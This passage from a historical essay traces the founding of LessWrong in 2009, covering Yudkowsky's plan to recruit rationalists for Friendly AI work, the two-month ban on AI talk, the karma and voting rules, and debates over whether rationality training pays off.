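The 13 posts are "Not Taking Over the World", nine posts from the debate, and the three on conscious machines. The narrow count leaves out four posts that the wiki assigns to the debate. Two are about disagreement in general, one is about failed predictions of technology, and one is about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Someone else might classify a few posts differently. In October 2007 Yudkowsky used AI as an important example in at least three posts, including "Pascal's Mugging", but none was mainly about AI.

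December was unusual, so 38% is not an average for the year, but the blog that month was largely about the far future rather than bias. Hanson contributed to this too, since he wrote more of the debate posts than Yudkowsky did.

### Complaints and requests

Most of the surviving evidence of how readers felt comes from early February 2009, when Yudkowsky apologised to those without "the slightest interest" in the Singularity for having "polluted" their blog. He explained that he had finally been writing down things that had built up in his mind for years. One commenter agreed that people were advertising self-improving AI too much, and wanted newcomers to have to work harder to find out about it. Another thought the Singularity movement already had too much support.

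Other readers had arrived because of AI. One wrote that any reader who became a billionaire might well fund the work, and that Yudkowsky should stop selling the idea and start the work. Another had been reading for only two months, so he had found the blog during or just after the debate. He had come for "the singularity/AI stuff", and he begged Yudkowsky to bring the subject back when he learned of the plan to ban it from the new site for two months.

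## The recruitment plan and the two-month ban on AI talk, February 2009

Yudkowsky (2009) announced the ban to Overcoming Bias readers in *And say no more of it* on 9 February, a few weeks before LessWrong opened. He also explained why he, an AI researcher, had spent more than two years writing about rationality, and said he hoped to recruit some of the people he taught. The post is the fullest account of his plan from the period.

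### What Yudkowsky wanted to protect

The announcement completed a line of thought that Yudkowsky had begun in January 2008 with "Something to Protect", which argued that people become rational when they care about something more than they care about their present way of thinking. He reasoned that someone who badly needs a result will look for a better method when the current one fails, instead of keeping it out of attachment. He did not say what he himself cared about. When a commenter asked where he had "skin in the game", he replied that answering in the post would have turned a piece on rationality into "overt propaganda", and told the commenter to read his website.

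He gave his answer in "The Thing That I Protect", which evidently appeared on 7 February 2009. He was moved by the thought of a humanity that "has its act together", and of children who grow up unable to understand the present world. He refused to settle for a bittersweet ending in which people fade away on Earth while robots leave for the stars. He was not working for the sake of Friendly AI itself, and wrote that doing so would make him "a strange and dangerous AI wannabe". The pattern of human values was not quite his answer either, although he thought that losing it would mean losing everything worthwhile in the future.

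Yudkowsky traced most of his odd behavior to two beliefs: that intelligence comes from order rather than chaos, and that humanity's future can be much better than its past. He thought changing human brains might also lead to a good future, but that a correctly designed AI, though dangerous, was the safest and shortest way. Designing one was an unsolved research problem, so he needed to reason well. He promised one last post on the subject before returning to "plain old rationality" on Monday.

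### Rationalists first

The last post began with a rule: "Anything done with an ulterior motive has to be done with a pure heart." Someone who writes about rationality to recruit for a cause still has to write well about rationality, and can't do that while constantly bringing up the cause. Yudkowsky admitted that he had broken this rule in the preceding months, when much of the blog was about AI.

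He said he had turned to rationality after years of trying to launch a Singularity movement directly, because "it just wasn't getting traction". He found the slow progress mysterious. If there had been no problem of Friendly AI, he would probably have devoted his life to cultivating rationality, and he guessed that he would have got much further by 2009. The New Atheists and the growing interest in Bayesian methods had already prepared an audience for it. But he distrusted the appeal of this work, because taking up an easier problem can be a way of avoiding a hard one.

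Yudkowsky wrote that he had many ulterior motives for blogging. One of the simpler ones was to first "produce rationalists", meaning people able to "shut up and multiply", and then recruit some of them.

To "shut up and multiply" is to do the arithmetic and accept the result even when it feels wrong. In his example from early 2008, a person can either save 400 lives for certain or take a 90% chance of saving 500. Many people prefer the certain 400. The expected number of lives saved by the gamble is

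0.9 × 500 = 450

so someone who cares only about the number of lives should take it. Commenters on "Something to Protect" argued about this. One pointed out that if the 500 were the last people alive, a 10% chance of human extinction might well outweigh the extra lives. Another noticed that the example described Yudkowsky's own career. He could almost certainly have saved several people in the following year by becoming a firefighter or a medical technician, but he had chosen to work on a threat with a very small chance of arriving in that year.

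The institute's appeal for support had the same structure: it asked people to give up a modest, certain good for a chance of affecting an enormous outcome. Yudkowsky thought a person who could not follow such an argument would never support the institute. A sceptic could reply that he was training people in the habit of thought most favourable to his own cause. Both claims may be true. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not help a donor judge the probabilities to put into it.

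He did not expect to recruit every rationalist he created, and the plan required him to care about their community for its own sake. He also thought the plan would fail if whatever had made the Singularity movement so hard to build spread to the new movement.

### The chain from flyers to an AI

To explain how a rationality movement might spread, Yudkowsky used an old example about a lawyer who spends an hour working in a soup kitchen. The lawyer would do more good by working that hour at the law firm and donating the pay, which would be enough to hire five people for the kitchen. But the visit keeps the lawyer involved, which makes a real donation more likely later. AI research offered outsiders nothing comparable to do, whereas supporters of a rationality movement could write to newspapers, get schools and companies to teach people about biases, hold events, start a magazine, and hand out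 copies of his essay "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" on campuses.

In principle, a supporter of Friendly AI should have been even keener to do these things. Yudkowsky described a chain of steps, here in order from first to last:

1. Volunteers hand out flyers and do other publicity, and the project gains support.
2. Supporters provide a regular flow of money, and mathematically able people come to understand at a gut level that minds are part of the natural world.
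3. The project recruits some of these people as theorists.
4. The theorists work out the theory of Friendly AI.
5. The team codes and teaches the AI.
6. Someone presses the "Run" button.

Let *V* be the good that a flyer does by making people more rational, *p* the chance that it also helps to produce a Friendly AI, and *W* the value of that help. The flyer's total expected value is

V + p × W

This can't be less than *V*, however small *p* is. Someone who accepts both purposes therefore has at least as much reason to hand out flyers as someone who cares only about rationality. Yet Yudkowsky thought that people who had the AI in mind lost interest in everything leading up to it. They came to treat research as sacred and found the ordinary work around it dull. People working only for human rationality had no such distant, glamorous goal to compare their work with.

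He offered no evidence for this beyond his own impressions. Volunteers for the institute could plausibly have felt useless, since it had told them for years that it needed a handful of exceptional theorists. If so, its recruiting notices might have contributed to that feeling as much as the idea of Friendly AI did. One commenter accepted the comparison and expected to be most useful "working in the soup kitchen on behalf of the lawyer", but wasn't sure what the work would be or where to find the lawyers.

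Yudkowsky also believed that AI, like quantum mechanics, Gödel's theorem and consciousness, makes some people "go funny in the head". He listed further hazards as joke programming commands that loaded modules of craziness about morality, futurism and noble causes. A commenter went much further and wrote that Friendly AI was too dangerous for almost anyone to think about, because trying to would bring out their insanity.

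### The terms of the ban

At Yudkowsky's request, LessWrong would open with a two-month ban on discussing Friendly AI and other topics connected with the Singularity or an intelligence explosion. He wanted to restore the balance after the winter's posts, keep a site for a general audience from shrinking to a few enthusiasts, and protect the new movement's energy.

Once the ban was over, supporters of Friendly AI and other causes could sometimes discuss them on the site. He thought this would be enough to recruit a fraction of the rationalists, and that anything more would "poison the community". He thought users should vote down anyone who kept steering conversations towards a cause, including his own.

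The site's About page had a shorter version of the ban, in which users were asked not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009. This version was stricter than the announcement in one respect, because it covered every kind of general AI. The only reason given was "to prevent topic drift" while the site was getting established. The page didn't mention the recruitment plan, so a newcomer who read it would have taken the rule for ordinary housekeeping.

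Users soon made fun of the ban. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Topic that must not be named*, they called the banned subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", after the villain of the Harry Potter books, and sometimes wrote of "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

Users also enforced the ban on each other. In a thread for unusual opinions, one user disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether an AI that only answered questions was possible. He added that large-scale brain simulation would fail and that computer science was nearly the worst background for an AI researcher. Another user thanked him and told him the subject had to wait until May. Somebody was surprised that LessWrong had a schedule, and another person quoted the rule from the About page. The replies were good-humoured, and the commenters went on to discuss the ban instead of AI.

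Some users wanted to keep AI and rationality separate even after April. Anna Salamon, who worked with the institute, suggested a sister site for discussing AI. People there could assume that everyone had read the material on rationality, while LessWrong's users would not need to know anything about AI. Another user preferred labels that would let readers hide posts and comments on topics such as Friendly AI, libertarian politics, the idea that people live in a simulation, and the site itself.

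Another user asked whether the ban covered Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly. Writers often call this being Omega and imagine it as a superintelligence. In practice, the ban did not cover it. *2009 Articles*, the LessWrong wiki's chronological list of that year's posts, includes several on Newcomb's problem and its variants from March and April, one of them by Yudkowsky. So users could discuss a superintelligent predictor as long as they did not ask how anyone would build it. A user also posted "Introducing CADIE" without consequence around 1 April, when Google pretended to have launched an artificial intelligence of that name.

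In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, from March 2009, Yudkowsky referred to his own cause without naming it. He mentioned "someone with a rationalist cause" who kept asking how the Raelians, a flying-saucer cult, could attract tens of thousands of people when the cause couldn't get even a thousand. Readers of the February posts could guess what kind of cause he meant. He warned against the obvious conclusion that rationalists should add some nonsense of their own.

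### The end of the ban

On about 26 April, a few days before the ban on AI talk was due to end, Salamon posted "SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns" for the Singularity Institute (SIAI). The post asked readers whether they wanted to improve humanity's chances of coping with the "risks and promises artificial intelligence may bring". It offered them a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area, with some possibility of staying on. A reader who had once tried to volunteer for Yudkowsky asked, "Why now?" The answer in the comments was that students would soon be free for the summer.

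That is a reasonable explanation, but the timing was awkward. The first prominent exception to the ban was a recruiting notice from the site founder's employer. It appeared about seven weeks after users could first write posts on LessWrong, so the institute began recruiting rationalists very soon after it started trying to produce them there. Most of the potential recruits had been reading Overcoming Bias for much longer, though.

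Yudkowsky's fear that discussion of AI would take over the site did not come true that spring. The wiki lists about fifty posts for May before Roko's "Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet", whose title refers to the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. None of the earlier titles is plainly about AI. They concern diets, willpower, religion, probability and whether rationality helps people win. AI may have come up more often in the comments, which can't be judged from the titles. But two months seem to have been long enough for users to establish other subjects, and many of them had never come to the site for AI.

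### A common interest of many causes

Yudkowsky returned to recruitment in more general terms while the ban was still in force. In "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", published on LessWrong on 29 March, he wrote that many causes gain from the spread of rationality, and called this a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site. He argued that some causes are hard to appreciate without a little more rationality than usual, giving atheism and the legalisation of marijuana as examples and his own institute as an extreme case. Frustrated after years of getting bogged down, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", a programming term that here meant pausing his main job to do the one it depended on.

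The online version of that sentence uses the institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so someone has edited it since. Because the original appeared during the ban, it may have used one of the jokes about an institute that nobody could name.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that "You can't capture all the value you create", and that trying to can have bad side effects. If atheists and campaigners for legalisation both put some effort into teaching people to face facts that spoil a satisfying argument, each group loses some of the people it taught to the other but gains some whom the other taught. They can also share teaching material. For this to work, supporters of each cause have to be able to stop talking about it for a while, "even though it is the best cause ever", and keep disputes about priorities to places set aside for them.

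Yudkowsky added an observation from "a certain person" who was taking over as president of "a certain organization", presumably Michael Vassar and the Singularity Institute. The organisation had had little luck telling people that supporting it was the best thing they could do, while the X Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for technical achievements, had done very well by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do. Yudkowsky found this convincing, because a claim to be the best invites comparison with every other good cause and needs much stronger proof, but adds little motivation.

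He answered the objection that a donor can spend a dollar only once by arguing that people don't treat all their money as one sum. They like to spread their gifts so that they will regret it less if one cause fails, and hearing about another cause may increase the total they give. If a group took rationalists from the common pool and never mentioned other causes to its own supporters, the others could stop mentioning it in the shared material. His tolerance had limits, and he doubted that someone who wanted to teach salsa dancing was working on the common project of human progress.

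This argument goes further than the February post, in which Yudkowsky restrained his recruiting mainly because he feared the effects of Friendly AI on the movement. In March he offered restraint as a bargain that would benefit everyone. He also saw a practical advantage for the supporters, who were often scattered and lonely. If they all thought of themselves as rationalists too, finding ten of them in any one city would be much more likely.

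### Serving two goals

A commenter called Nominull raised the first serious objection to the February post, writing that a person can maximise only one variable. Nominull argued that anyone who considers a second goal when making choices will not fully achieve the first, so Yudkowsky could not faithfully serve his overt purpose while doing anything for his ulterior one.

Yudkowsky replied in one sentence. He asked Nominull to imagine agents who are not perfect Bayesians, and to consider when aiming directly at a goal is a poor way to achieve it. An example with invented numbers makes this clearer. If *N* people read a site and a fraction *r* of them join the institute, the number of recruits is

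N × r

Suppose a site purely about rationality has 10,000 readers and 2% of them join, giving 200 recruits. Constant talk about AI might double that share to 4% but cut the readership to 3,000, leaving 120 recruits. A recruiter who wants as many recruits as possible should then avoid the subject most of the time.

The reply explains why the two goals can be compatible, but not why they always would be. Yudkowsky had to decide every day what to write about, and an essay on quantum physics might attract a future AI theorist while boring a reader who wanted help with everyday decisions. In such cases Nominull was right, and Yudkowsky had to choose between the goals. The example also makes restraint look like a recruiting technique, whereas Yudkowsky had said that he must care about the community for its own sake. His best answer was the promise not to recruit everyone, because it gave up some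 possible recruits without claiming that this would always help him. Others could check whether he kept the promise by watching how often he and the institute brought up AI.

### Theorists or programmers

Another objection concerned the middle of the chain, where theorists finish the theory before anyone writes the program. Richard Kennaway, a regular commenter, compared this to the "waterfall" method of software development, in which each stage is completed before the next begins. Many programmers consider that method discredited. He said that if he had concrete ideas for a strong AI, he would start coding at once and worry about Friendliness only when the program worked well enough to make it a serious question. "Irresponsible? Maybe," he wrote, but he thought working out the whole theory first had no chance of producing any AI.

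Yudkowsky answered that a method that suits a new website need not suit a machine that starts out less intelligent than its makers and ends up more intelligent than they are. He also pointed out that many researchers had already tried writing an AI to see whether it worked, and had not achieved human-level intelligence. Kennaway agreed, but said that the failure of one approach did not mean its opposite would succeed. He said most of what he had read about the architecture of minds looked like "word salad". Another commenter asked whether anyone could have invented the glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing moving shapes in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, by reading the game's rules without ever running it.

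This dispute mattered for recruitment because, if Kennaway was right, the institute needed people who were good at building and testing programs, and hundreds of essays on how to think were an indirect way to find them. AI has since advanced mostly through large experiments with systems whose workings nobody fully understood beforehand, which supports Kennaway's view of how to produce intelligence. Yudkowsky's worry was whether people who work that way can make the result safe, and these advances do not settle that question.

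Yudkowsky also answered Hollerith, the reader who had complained that the Singularity movement was too popular. He thought Hollerith might mean "mutant alternate versions" of the idea, which had taken over public attention and had millions of dollars behind them. He was glad the public had been slow to accept them. He wrote that the institute might eventually have to change its name, but nobody had thought of a good alternative.

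### Separating the site from the institute

After LessWrong had opened and begun to hold meetings in London, a user returned to the February post and wrote that it was why the site needed to separate from the institute. He did not mind posts about the institute, which he ignored as he did Wikipedia's fundraising banners. But he thought LessWrong had a superb mission statement, "A community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality", and that every contributor should keep to it.

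Another user replied that other causes could recruit too, as Yudkowsky had proposed in March 2009, and asked why none had done so. Many users had interests unrelated to the institute, and Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that other causes would be welcome, yet the institute was the only organised cause on the site. The first user then recommended Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, which needed volunteers' knowledge more than their money. Someone encouraged him to lead by example and write a post about it.

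Nobody in the exchange explained why other causes were absent. One likely reason is that an invitation did not put them on an equal footing with the institute, whose best-known researcher had written most of the archive and whose staff took part in the discussions. An atheist organisation would have had to send people to a site that another group had built, to attract readers whom that group had already taught. The users were also few and scattered in 2009, and an organisation that only wanted more members could recruit them more easily elsewhere.

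The institute did not behave like one of several causes sharing LessWrong. In a 2010 call for volunteers, it listed lesswrong.com beside its own home page among the sites it wanted them to promote. In SIAI (2010), the institute told LessWrong's users that it was tackling "the world's most important task" and invited them to apply for a summer fellowship. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had advised supporters to describe a project as cool and to save claims of top priority for a separate forum. The institute may well have believed its claim, but making it on LessWrong ignored the terms on which he had invited other causes to share the site.

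### Did Yudkowsky conceal his motive?

Yudkowsky told readers in February 2009 that he had ulterior motives, described one of them, and set out each step between a flyer and an AI. He did so under his own name, on the blog his readers already followed, before LessWrong opened, and he invited comments on the plan. A critic could still say that he attracted people with one subject in order to enlist them for another, but could not fairly accuse him of lying about it.

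He had also never hidden whom he worked for. In 2006 he told Hanson in a comment that he was looking for allies. By the time of "Something to Protect", some readers knew enough to joke about demands for donations to the Singularity Institute. Another commenter on that essay had an "uncomfortable feeling" that the blog would attract libertarians and people who wanted to live more or less forever, and would brand everyone else irrational.

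The timing is harder to defend. By February 2009 he had written most of the Sequences. Readers who had accepted his views on evidence, evolution and morality learned only then that one of his aims had been to find people to help him build an AI. As with the essays on evolution, they could not take this aim into account while reading. He left the cause out of "Something to Protect" because he thought it would have spoiled the essay. That may justify the omission there, but it doesn't explain why he waited so long to describe the plan anywhere on the blog.

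Few people who joined LessWrong later would have seen the February post. In *Open Thread April 2009* (2009), a newcomer asked how old the site was and why it had split off from Overcoming Bias. The ban made things worse for such newcomers, because during their first weeks nobody was supposed to mention the subject that had led Yudkowsky to create the site. His essay of 29 March partly made up for this, since he published it on LessWrong itself and said openly that he was creating rationalists because his institute needed them. But he mentioned the institute in the middle of an argument about cooperation between causes, and did not explain what it did.

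The volunteers who summarised the February post for the archive mentioned the excess of Singularity posts and the two-month ban but left out the recruiting, so later readers could miss the plan even if they looked for the post. One LessWrong user later wrote that he still suspected everything Yudkowsky did was a means to an end, and asked whether Yudkowsky had taken up rationality in order to plead for Friendly AI. Another user replied with a link to the essay of 29 March.

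Others had read a great deal without taking the institute's work seriously. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (December 2009), Salamon invited LessWrong users to come and work on the institute's projects. An 18-year-old who had left high school replied that he had read many of the essays and watched many videos, but "had never realized that people were actually working on these problems". He asked what skills he should learn to be of use.

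## LessWrong opens as a community site, spring 2009

By late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two main writers on Overcoming Bias, both wanted to write less for it. On 17 November, in *Whither OB?* (2008), Yudkowsky told readers that Hanson would cut back after their debate on AI, and that he was "way over schedule" and would stop posting daily. He saw three possible futures for the blog. Seven or so people could each write one good post a week. The blog could become a community site, where anyone could post, readers voted, and editors moved the best work to a front page. Or it could close, with its archive still online.

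The blog's most popular post gave Yudkowsky some hope for a community. Kai Chang, who was not one of the regulars, had written it about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture. Yudkowsky wondered what would happen if a tenth of the readers each sent in one story that good, but neither he nor Hanson had time to vet them all. As a compromise, he proposed running fewer posts on the blog and creating a separate site for readers' contributions. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute had both offered funding if necessary.

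Most commenters were happy with fewer posts, and several had fallen far behind. They were less keen on voting. One thought that Digg, Reddit and Slashdot, where users rated each other's contributions, had drifted towards in-groups and undemanding topics. Another imagined a member who recommended the Bible as the cure for bias and got his friends to vote for the post. Commenters suggested human moderators, real names, a joining fee or complete anonymity instead. One reader called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" and doubted it was worth remaking without them.

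### One blog becomes two sites

On 27 January 2009 Yudkowsky announced a sister site, tentatively named "Less Wrong", which would use Reddit's open-source code. All posts would appear there first, and readers would vote them up or down. The chief editors would then promote the best ones to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the new site's front page. Because Google discouraged duplicate pages, a promoted post would disappear from LessWrong and reappear on the blog with its comments. Yudkowsky added that the editors might separate the two sites again if readers didn't write enough good posts.

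A commenter under the announcement, evidently Hanson, sounded less committed. He described the new website as Yudkowsky's project and said that he would "tentatively" promote some posts to the blog, for as long as their quality and relevance justified it. He treated the site and the blog as separate publications, not as parts of one as Yudkowsky had.

By March 2009 there were two sites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. According to a notice of 5 March on the blog's front page (Overcoming Bias, 2009), each site's sidebar would show the other's five most recent posts, and readers shouldn't expect further regular summaries. The notice did not mention promotion between the sites. LessWrong had its own front page, and editors promoted posts to it.

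Trike Apps, an Australian software company, hosted and maintained the site. In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky (2009) asked for volunteers who could program in Python. He named the Future of Humanity Institute as the sponsor and repeated the disclaimer of endorsement that Hanson had used in 2006. The page did not mention the Singularity Institute, although it employed him and had offered money in November. A newcomer would therefore have connected the site with Oxford rather than with an organisation trying to build an AI.

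### The opening date

LessWrong launched after 1 February 2009, the date reference works sometimes give. On 27 January Yudkowsky thought one or two weeks of work remained, and on 9 February he was still writing about it as a future site. He posted the About page on 23 February. Two days later he invited people to describe how they became rationalists, and on 26 February he opened a thread for reporting bugs, *Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features* (2009).

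Users could comment by then, but not publish their own posts. One asked in the bug thread for a statement of what counted as on-topic "before people can submit their own posts". LessWrong opened to comments in the last week of February and to users' posts on 5 March, which explains why some histories date the opening to February and others to March.

### Votes, karma and promotion

Outsiders who wanted to write for Overcoming Bias had to email an essay to Hanson. On LessWrong, anyone who registered could comment, and other users' votes on those comments made up the person's karma. A user with 20 karma points could publish a post without approval. Yudkowsky and Hanson, as administrators, could let people post before they reached 20, but Yudkowsky didn't expect to do this often.

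The threshold gave would-be writers a reason to join the discussion first. An active commenter could reach it in days, and people did. *Less Wrong: Progress Report* (Yudkowsky 2009) reports 12,428 comments on 113 articles, about 110 each, and 100 of the articles had appeared since 5 March. The report is dated April, but a commenter described it as a month old and edited, so the figures may be from March. Yudkowsky wrote that having to go through an editor had been "a much greater barrier to potential contributors than I realized".

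At first a vote on a post counted the same as a vote on a comment. The administrators later made votes on posts worth ten points, because some users had said that karma was part of their reason for contributing. A user's score was then

karma = 10 × (upvotes − downvotes on posts) + (upvotes − downvotes on comments)

Two net upvotes on a post now earned a user as much karma as 20 net upvotes on comments. The change rewarded people for starting discussions, but it also meant that one popular post could earn more than weeks of useful replies.

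Votes also affected what people saw. Replies appeared beneath the comment they answered, and readers could sort them by score. The software hid comments with a score of −3 or lower unless a reader chose to open them. Users could cast at most four downvotes for each point of their own karma, so someone who had never contributed could not downvote. These rules gave regular participants some of the work that Hanson and Yudkowsky had done as editors.

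The karma software apparently could not display negative numbers. One user suggested a new name for karma, received only downvotes, and a few days later found a score of 4,294,967,293. That figure is 2³² − 3, which is how a computer shows −3 if it treats a 32-bit number as positive.

A more lasting problem was that people voted for what they agreed with. Users complained about it in the bug thread, and one proposed separate votes for quality and agreement. Yudkowsky wanted to test the idea once he had more programmers. Another user, Marcello, wrote a browser extension that hid authors' names and scores so readers could judge a comment without knowing what others thought. The extension followed a post by Johnicholas on how votes carry less information when each voter has seen the earlier ones.

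Under the progress report, a user called Marshall gave the harshest account of how this worked. He said that he had deleted his account, that other users had voted his comments down, and that Yudkowsky had publicly asked people to do so because the comments were vague. Yudkowsky apparently suspected him of posting comments to collect points. With Marshall's comments gone, other people could not check who was right. Another participant thought that users rewarded dissent when it was well argued and punished it only when it was badly expressed, but were more lenient toward badly expressed agreement. If so, to reach 20 points, a newcomer who disagreed with the regulars had to write better than one who agreed.

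Editors chose which posts to promote to the front page. They considered popularity along with new content, clear argument, good writing and importance, so a post with a high score might still not appear where casual visitors would see it.

### The old essays at the new address

Yudkowsky moved his essays from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong as "seed content", the term used on his website. Links to the old addresses redirected to the new ones. Some essays were damaged in the move. One contained stray Japanese characters, and another was missing its author's name and was labeled "deleted".

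The forwarding brought LessWrong an audience, because old links to these essays now led to the new site. It also meant that a site for everyone's writing opened with hundreds of posts by Yudkowsky. On the About page he listed fifteen sample posts, fourteen of his own and one by Hanson, and directed people who wanted to read the site systematically to the Sequences. New authors could write as often as they liked, but the discussion they were joining already used his vocabulary.

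Other contributors' posts stayed on Overcoming Bias. Chris Masse, the prediction-market blogger, noticed that the economist Justin Wolfers's four posts were still there after Yudkowsky's had gone, and concluded that Hanson had carried out a "purge". Hanson replied in a comment on Masse's blog, reproduced in Midas Oracle's *Robin Hanson*, that Yudkowsky had asked for his posts to be moved and nobody else had.

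### Why the two men went separate ways

Hanson wrote in the same comment that Yudkowsky "choose to move in order to build a community" with "fancy comment karma software". This fits Yudkowsky's request in November 2008 for voting and better threading. But software alone doesn't explain why there had to be two sites, since the new program could have run both. A LessWrong user recalled that Hanson had been apprehensive about trusting his blog to new software. Hanson had spent time in his youth with the developers of Xanadu, an ambitious hypertext project, and users joked that the experience had made him wary. Any such worry was temporary, since the programmers of LessWrong's software later wrote code for his new site too.

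Hanson writes on the About page of Overcoming Bias that he made the blog his own after its topics drifted and Yudkowsky moved. In an earlier version, he added that Tyler Cowen had warned him from the start that lead authors' personalities define a blog better than its topic does, and that he had come to agree. The winter's posts on AI show that the topics had drifted. It is harder to tell when Hanson decided he wanted a personal blog, and he may have done so only after Yudkowsky left. On 6 March 2009 another author was still posting there and referring to "Robin" in the third person, so Hanson had not yet made it a one-man blog when LessWrong opened.

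One LessWrong user thought the simplest explanation for the separate sites was that Yudkowsky wanted a community and Hanson wanted a place for his own writing. Someone objected that different goals don't require different sites unless they conflict. The goals did conflict over editing, because a site where anyone with 20 points can publish needs either loose standards for its front page or editors who put in a lot of time, and Hanson had wanted to spend less time on the blog.

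There is little sign that Hanson and Yudkowsky quarreled. Hanson wrote some of LessWrong's first posts, including "Test Your Rationality" on 1 March, and his "Rational Me or We?" was the second-highest-scoring post when Yudkowsky wrote his progress report. The evidence best supports the view that Yudkowsky wanted a community more than Hanson did, and that the plan for a shared front page was dropped while the site was being built.

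### How rationalists might organise

Yudkowsky had saved his last series of essays for the new site. *The Craft and the Community* ran through March and April 2009 and was about how people might develop rationality together. Discussion of AI was off limits at the time, and the series would have made sense to a reader who had never heard of AI.

Yudkowsky wrote first about teaching. "Raising the Sanity Waterline" compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine. It argued that abolishing religion would leave the bad reasoning that supports it, just as removing the canary would leave the gas. Yudkowsky asked what one could teach, without mentioning religion, that would make people reason well enough to give it up by themselves. He had chosen the same method for his own cause, teaching people general reasoning skills that could lead them to it.

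In his next essays, Yudkowsky wrote that the craft of rationality was poorly developed. *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries* summarises his complaint in "A Sense That More Is Possible" that people who call themselves rationalists don't seem to gain much from it, and that nobody sees this as a problem. He also wrote that they get less systematic training than a new black belt gets in hitting people. "Epistemic Viciousness" took its title from an essay by the philosopher Gillian Russell on martial arts schools. Students who rarely have real fights can't tell whether a technique works, so they rely on the teacher, tradition and the years they have already spent training. Yudkowsky thought a school of rationality could develop the same problem. He gave psychotherapy as another warning because he thought its practitioners had won prestige by founding new schools rather than by getting better results.

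"3 Levels of Rationality Verification", dated 15 March, was his attempt at a remedy. It distinguished tests by what they can establish:

| Test | How it works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | A teacher or school takes on a real problem, such as running a hedge fund | Success doesn't reveal which part of the training caused it |
| Experimental | Each of a hundred students takes the same measurement, such as a well-validated survey | Students who want a good score may learn to game it |
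| Organisational | An institution uses the result to judge people who have strong reasons to cheat | It is the hardest kind to design |

An experimental test would have been the most useful to LessWrong, because the site's users could have taught two groups by different methods and compared the results. The only score they had was karma, which measured whether other users liked what a person wrote.

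Other essays in the series were about cooperation. Yudkowsky thought people who prided themselves on independent thought were quick to object and slow to voice agreement. A speaker who asks such an audience for support hears only from the objectors, even if most of the audience is in favour. He argued that a group which can't tolerate agreement is no more rational than one which can't tolerate dissent. In "Your Price for Joining", from late March, he advised people to stop demanding that a project fix every flaw before they would help. In "Church vs. Taskforce", he considered what rationalists could learn from religious congregations, which give their members company and practical help. He preferred groups that formed around a shared task, with friendship as a by-product.

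Eight years later, Constantin (2017) wrote in *The Craft is Not The Community* that the rationalist community in Berkeley had become mainly a haven for people who didn't fit in elsewhere. She was glad it existed, but thought the name "rationalist" suited it less and less.

In "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", posted on 21 April, Yudkowsky argued that online communities decline because their members are too reluctant to exclude people who lower the standard. Good contributors then leave, which lowers it further. He thought educated people were especially reluctant because they saw any removal of comments as censorship, and he urged LessWrong's users to vote down bad comments without feeling guilty. The argument is plausible for spam and abuse but riskier for opinions, because users who vote by agreement will drive out dissenters while thinking they are removing bad comments. Marshall, who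 believed this had happened to him, called the result "a recipe for political correctness".

### Did the training do any good?

The best-known reply to Yudkowsky that spring was *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (Alexander 2009), posted on 9 April by Scott Alexander, who wrote as Yvain and later became a well-known psychiatrist and blogger. Yudkowsky had just proposed in "Mandatory Secret Identities" that teachers of rationality should first have succeeded at something else, and Alexander wrote that he "finally snapped" in response.

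He did not dispute that clear thinking is better than stupidity, but he questioned the practical benefits of what he called "x-rationality", the techniques learned from Overcoming Bias, LessWrong or a similar programme beyond the good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person. By benefits he meant things such as money, status and scientific discovery, not the pleasure of understanding. He had gained a lot of clarity from the blogs but could think of almost no practical benefit.

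Alexander's evidence was modest. In March another user, Vladimir Nesov, had asked people to list the ways rationality had improved their lives. Only a handful answered, and most of the answers weren't very practical. Alexander pointed out that even a useless method should produce some satisfied customers, because people who have spent months learning something want to believe that it helped. He also cited Alfred Korzybski, who taught a system for clearer thinking called General Semantics in the first half of the twentieth century. Korzybski's students did not include an unusual number of geniuses, and the only follower Alexander knew of who had turned Korzybski's ideas into fame and fortune was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology.

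Alexander then had to explain how better decisions could fail to make people more successful. Part of his answer was akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided is best. He compared willpower to the scarce ingredient in a chemical reaction, where adding more of the other ingredients produces nothing extra. He also thought that people who talk nonsense about politics reason well about their own business, and that many skills work like pool, which nobody learns by studying calculus. Finally, success depends on looks, intelligence, social skills and luck. He guessed that the correlation between x-rationality and success was about 0.1, and perhaps 0.2 in finance. Since the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that it accounts for,

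0.1² = 0.01 and 0.2² = 0.04

so on his guess the training would account for 1% of the differences in success between people, or 4% in finance.

He proposed an experiment that readers could do at home. For a week or a month, they would count their conscious decisions, note those where x-rationality had at least a one-in-three chance of changing the result, and record whether they then did what they had decided. His own results after a few days were "not pretty". Suppose that someone makes 200 such decisions in a month, that the training changes 5% of them, and that the person follows through on half:

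200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5

Five better decisions a month would matter little if they were all minor, but much more if one of them were the choice of a career. A short diary would probably miss decisions that important. Alexander admitted that the experiment had hardly any controls and that taking part might itself make people more careful.

The replies did not supply the missing evidence. One commenter listed predictable mistakes that training should prevent, such as spending years qualifying for a well-paid job without looking up what it pays, or driving too close to the car in front to save half a second. These are real mistakes, and they show that people have room to improve, but they are not evidence that reading LessWrong improves them.

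Yudkowsky conceded in his answer that he had developed his techniques while working on his own problem, and that readers were seeing the "backwash" of methods never designed for everyday life. He wrote that someone might need his full procedure for questioning a deep belief once a year. He hoped that others would extend the art to their own problems and report what they learned. Alexander replied that Yudkowsky was a poor test case because he was trying to design a mind, and philosophical clarity had a practical benefit in that work. Both men were now saying that the essays suited a researcher on Friendly AI better than a doctor or a businessman. That helped the plan to recruit such researchers but made the essays less attractive as general education.

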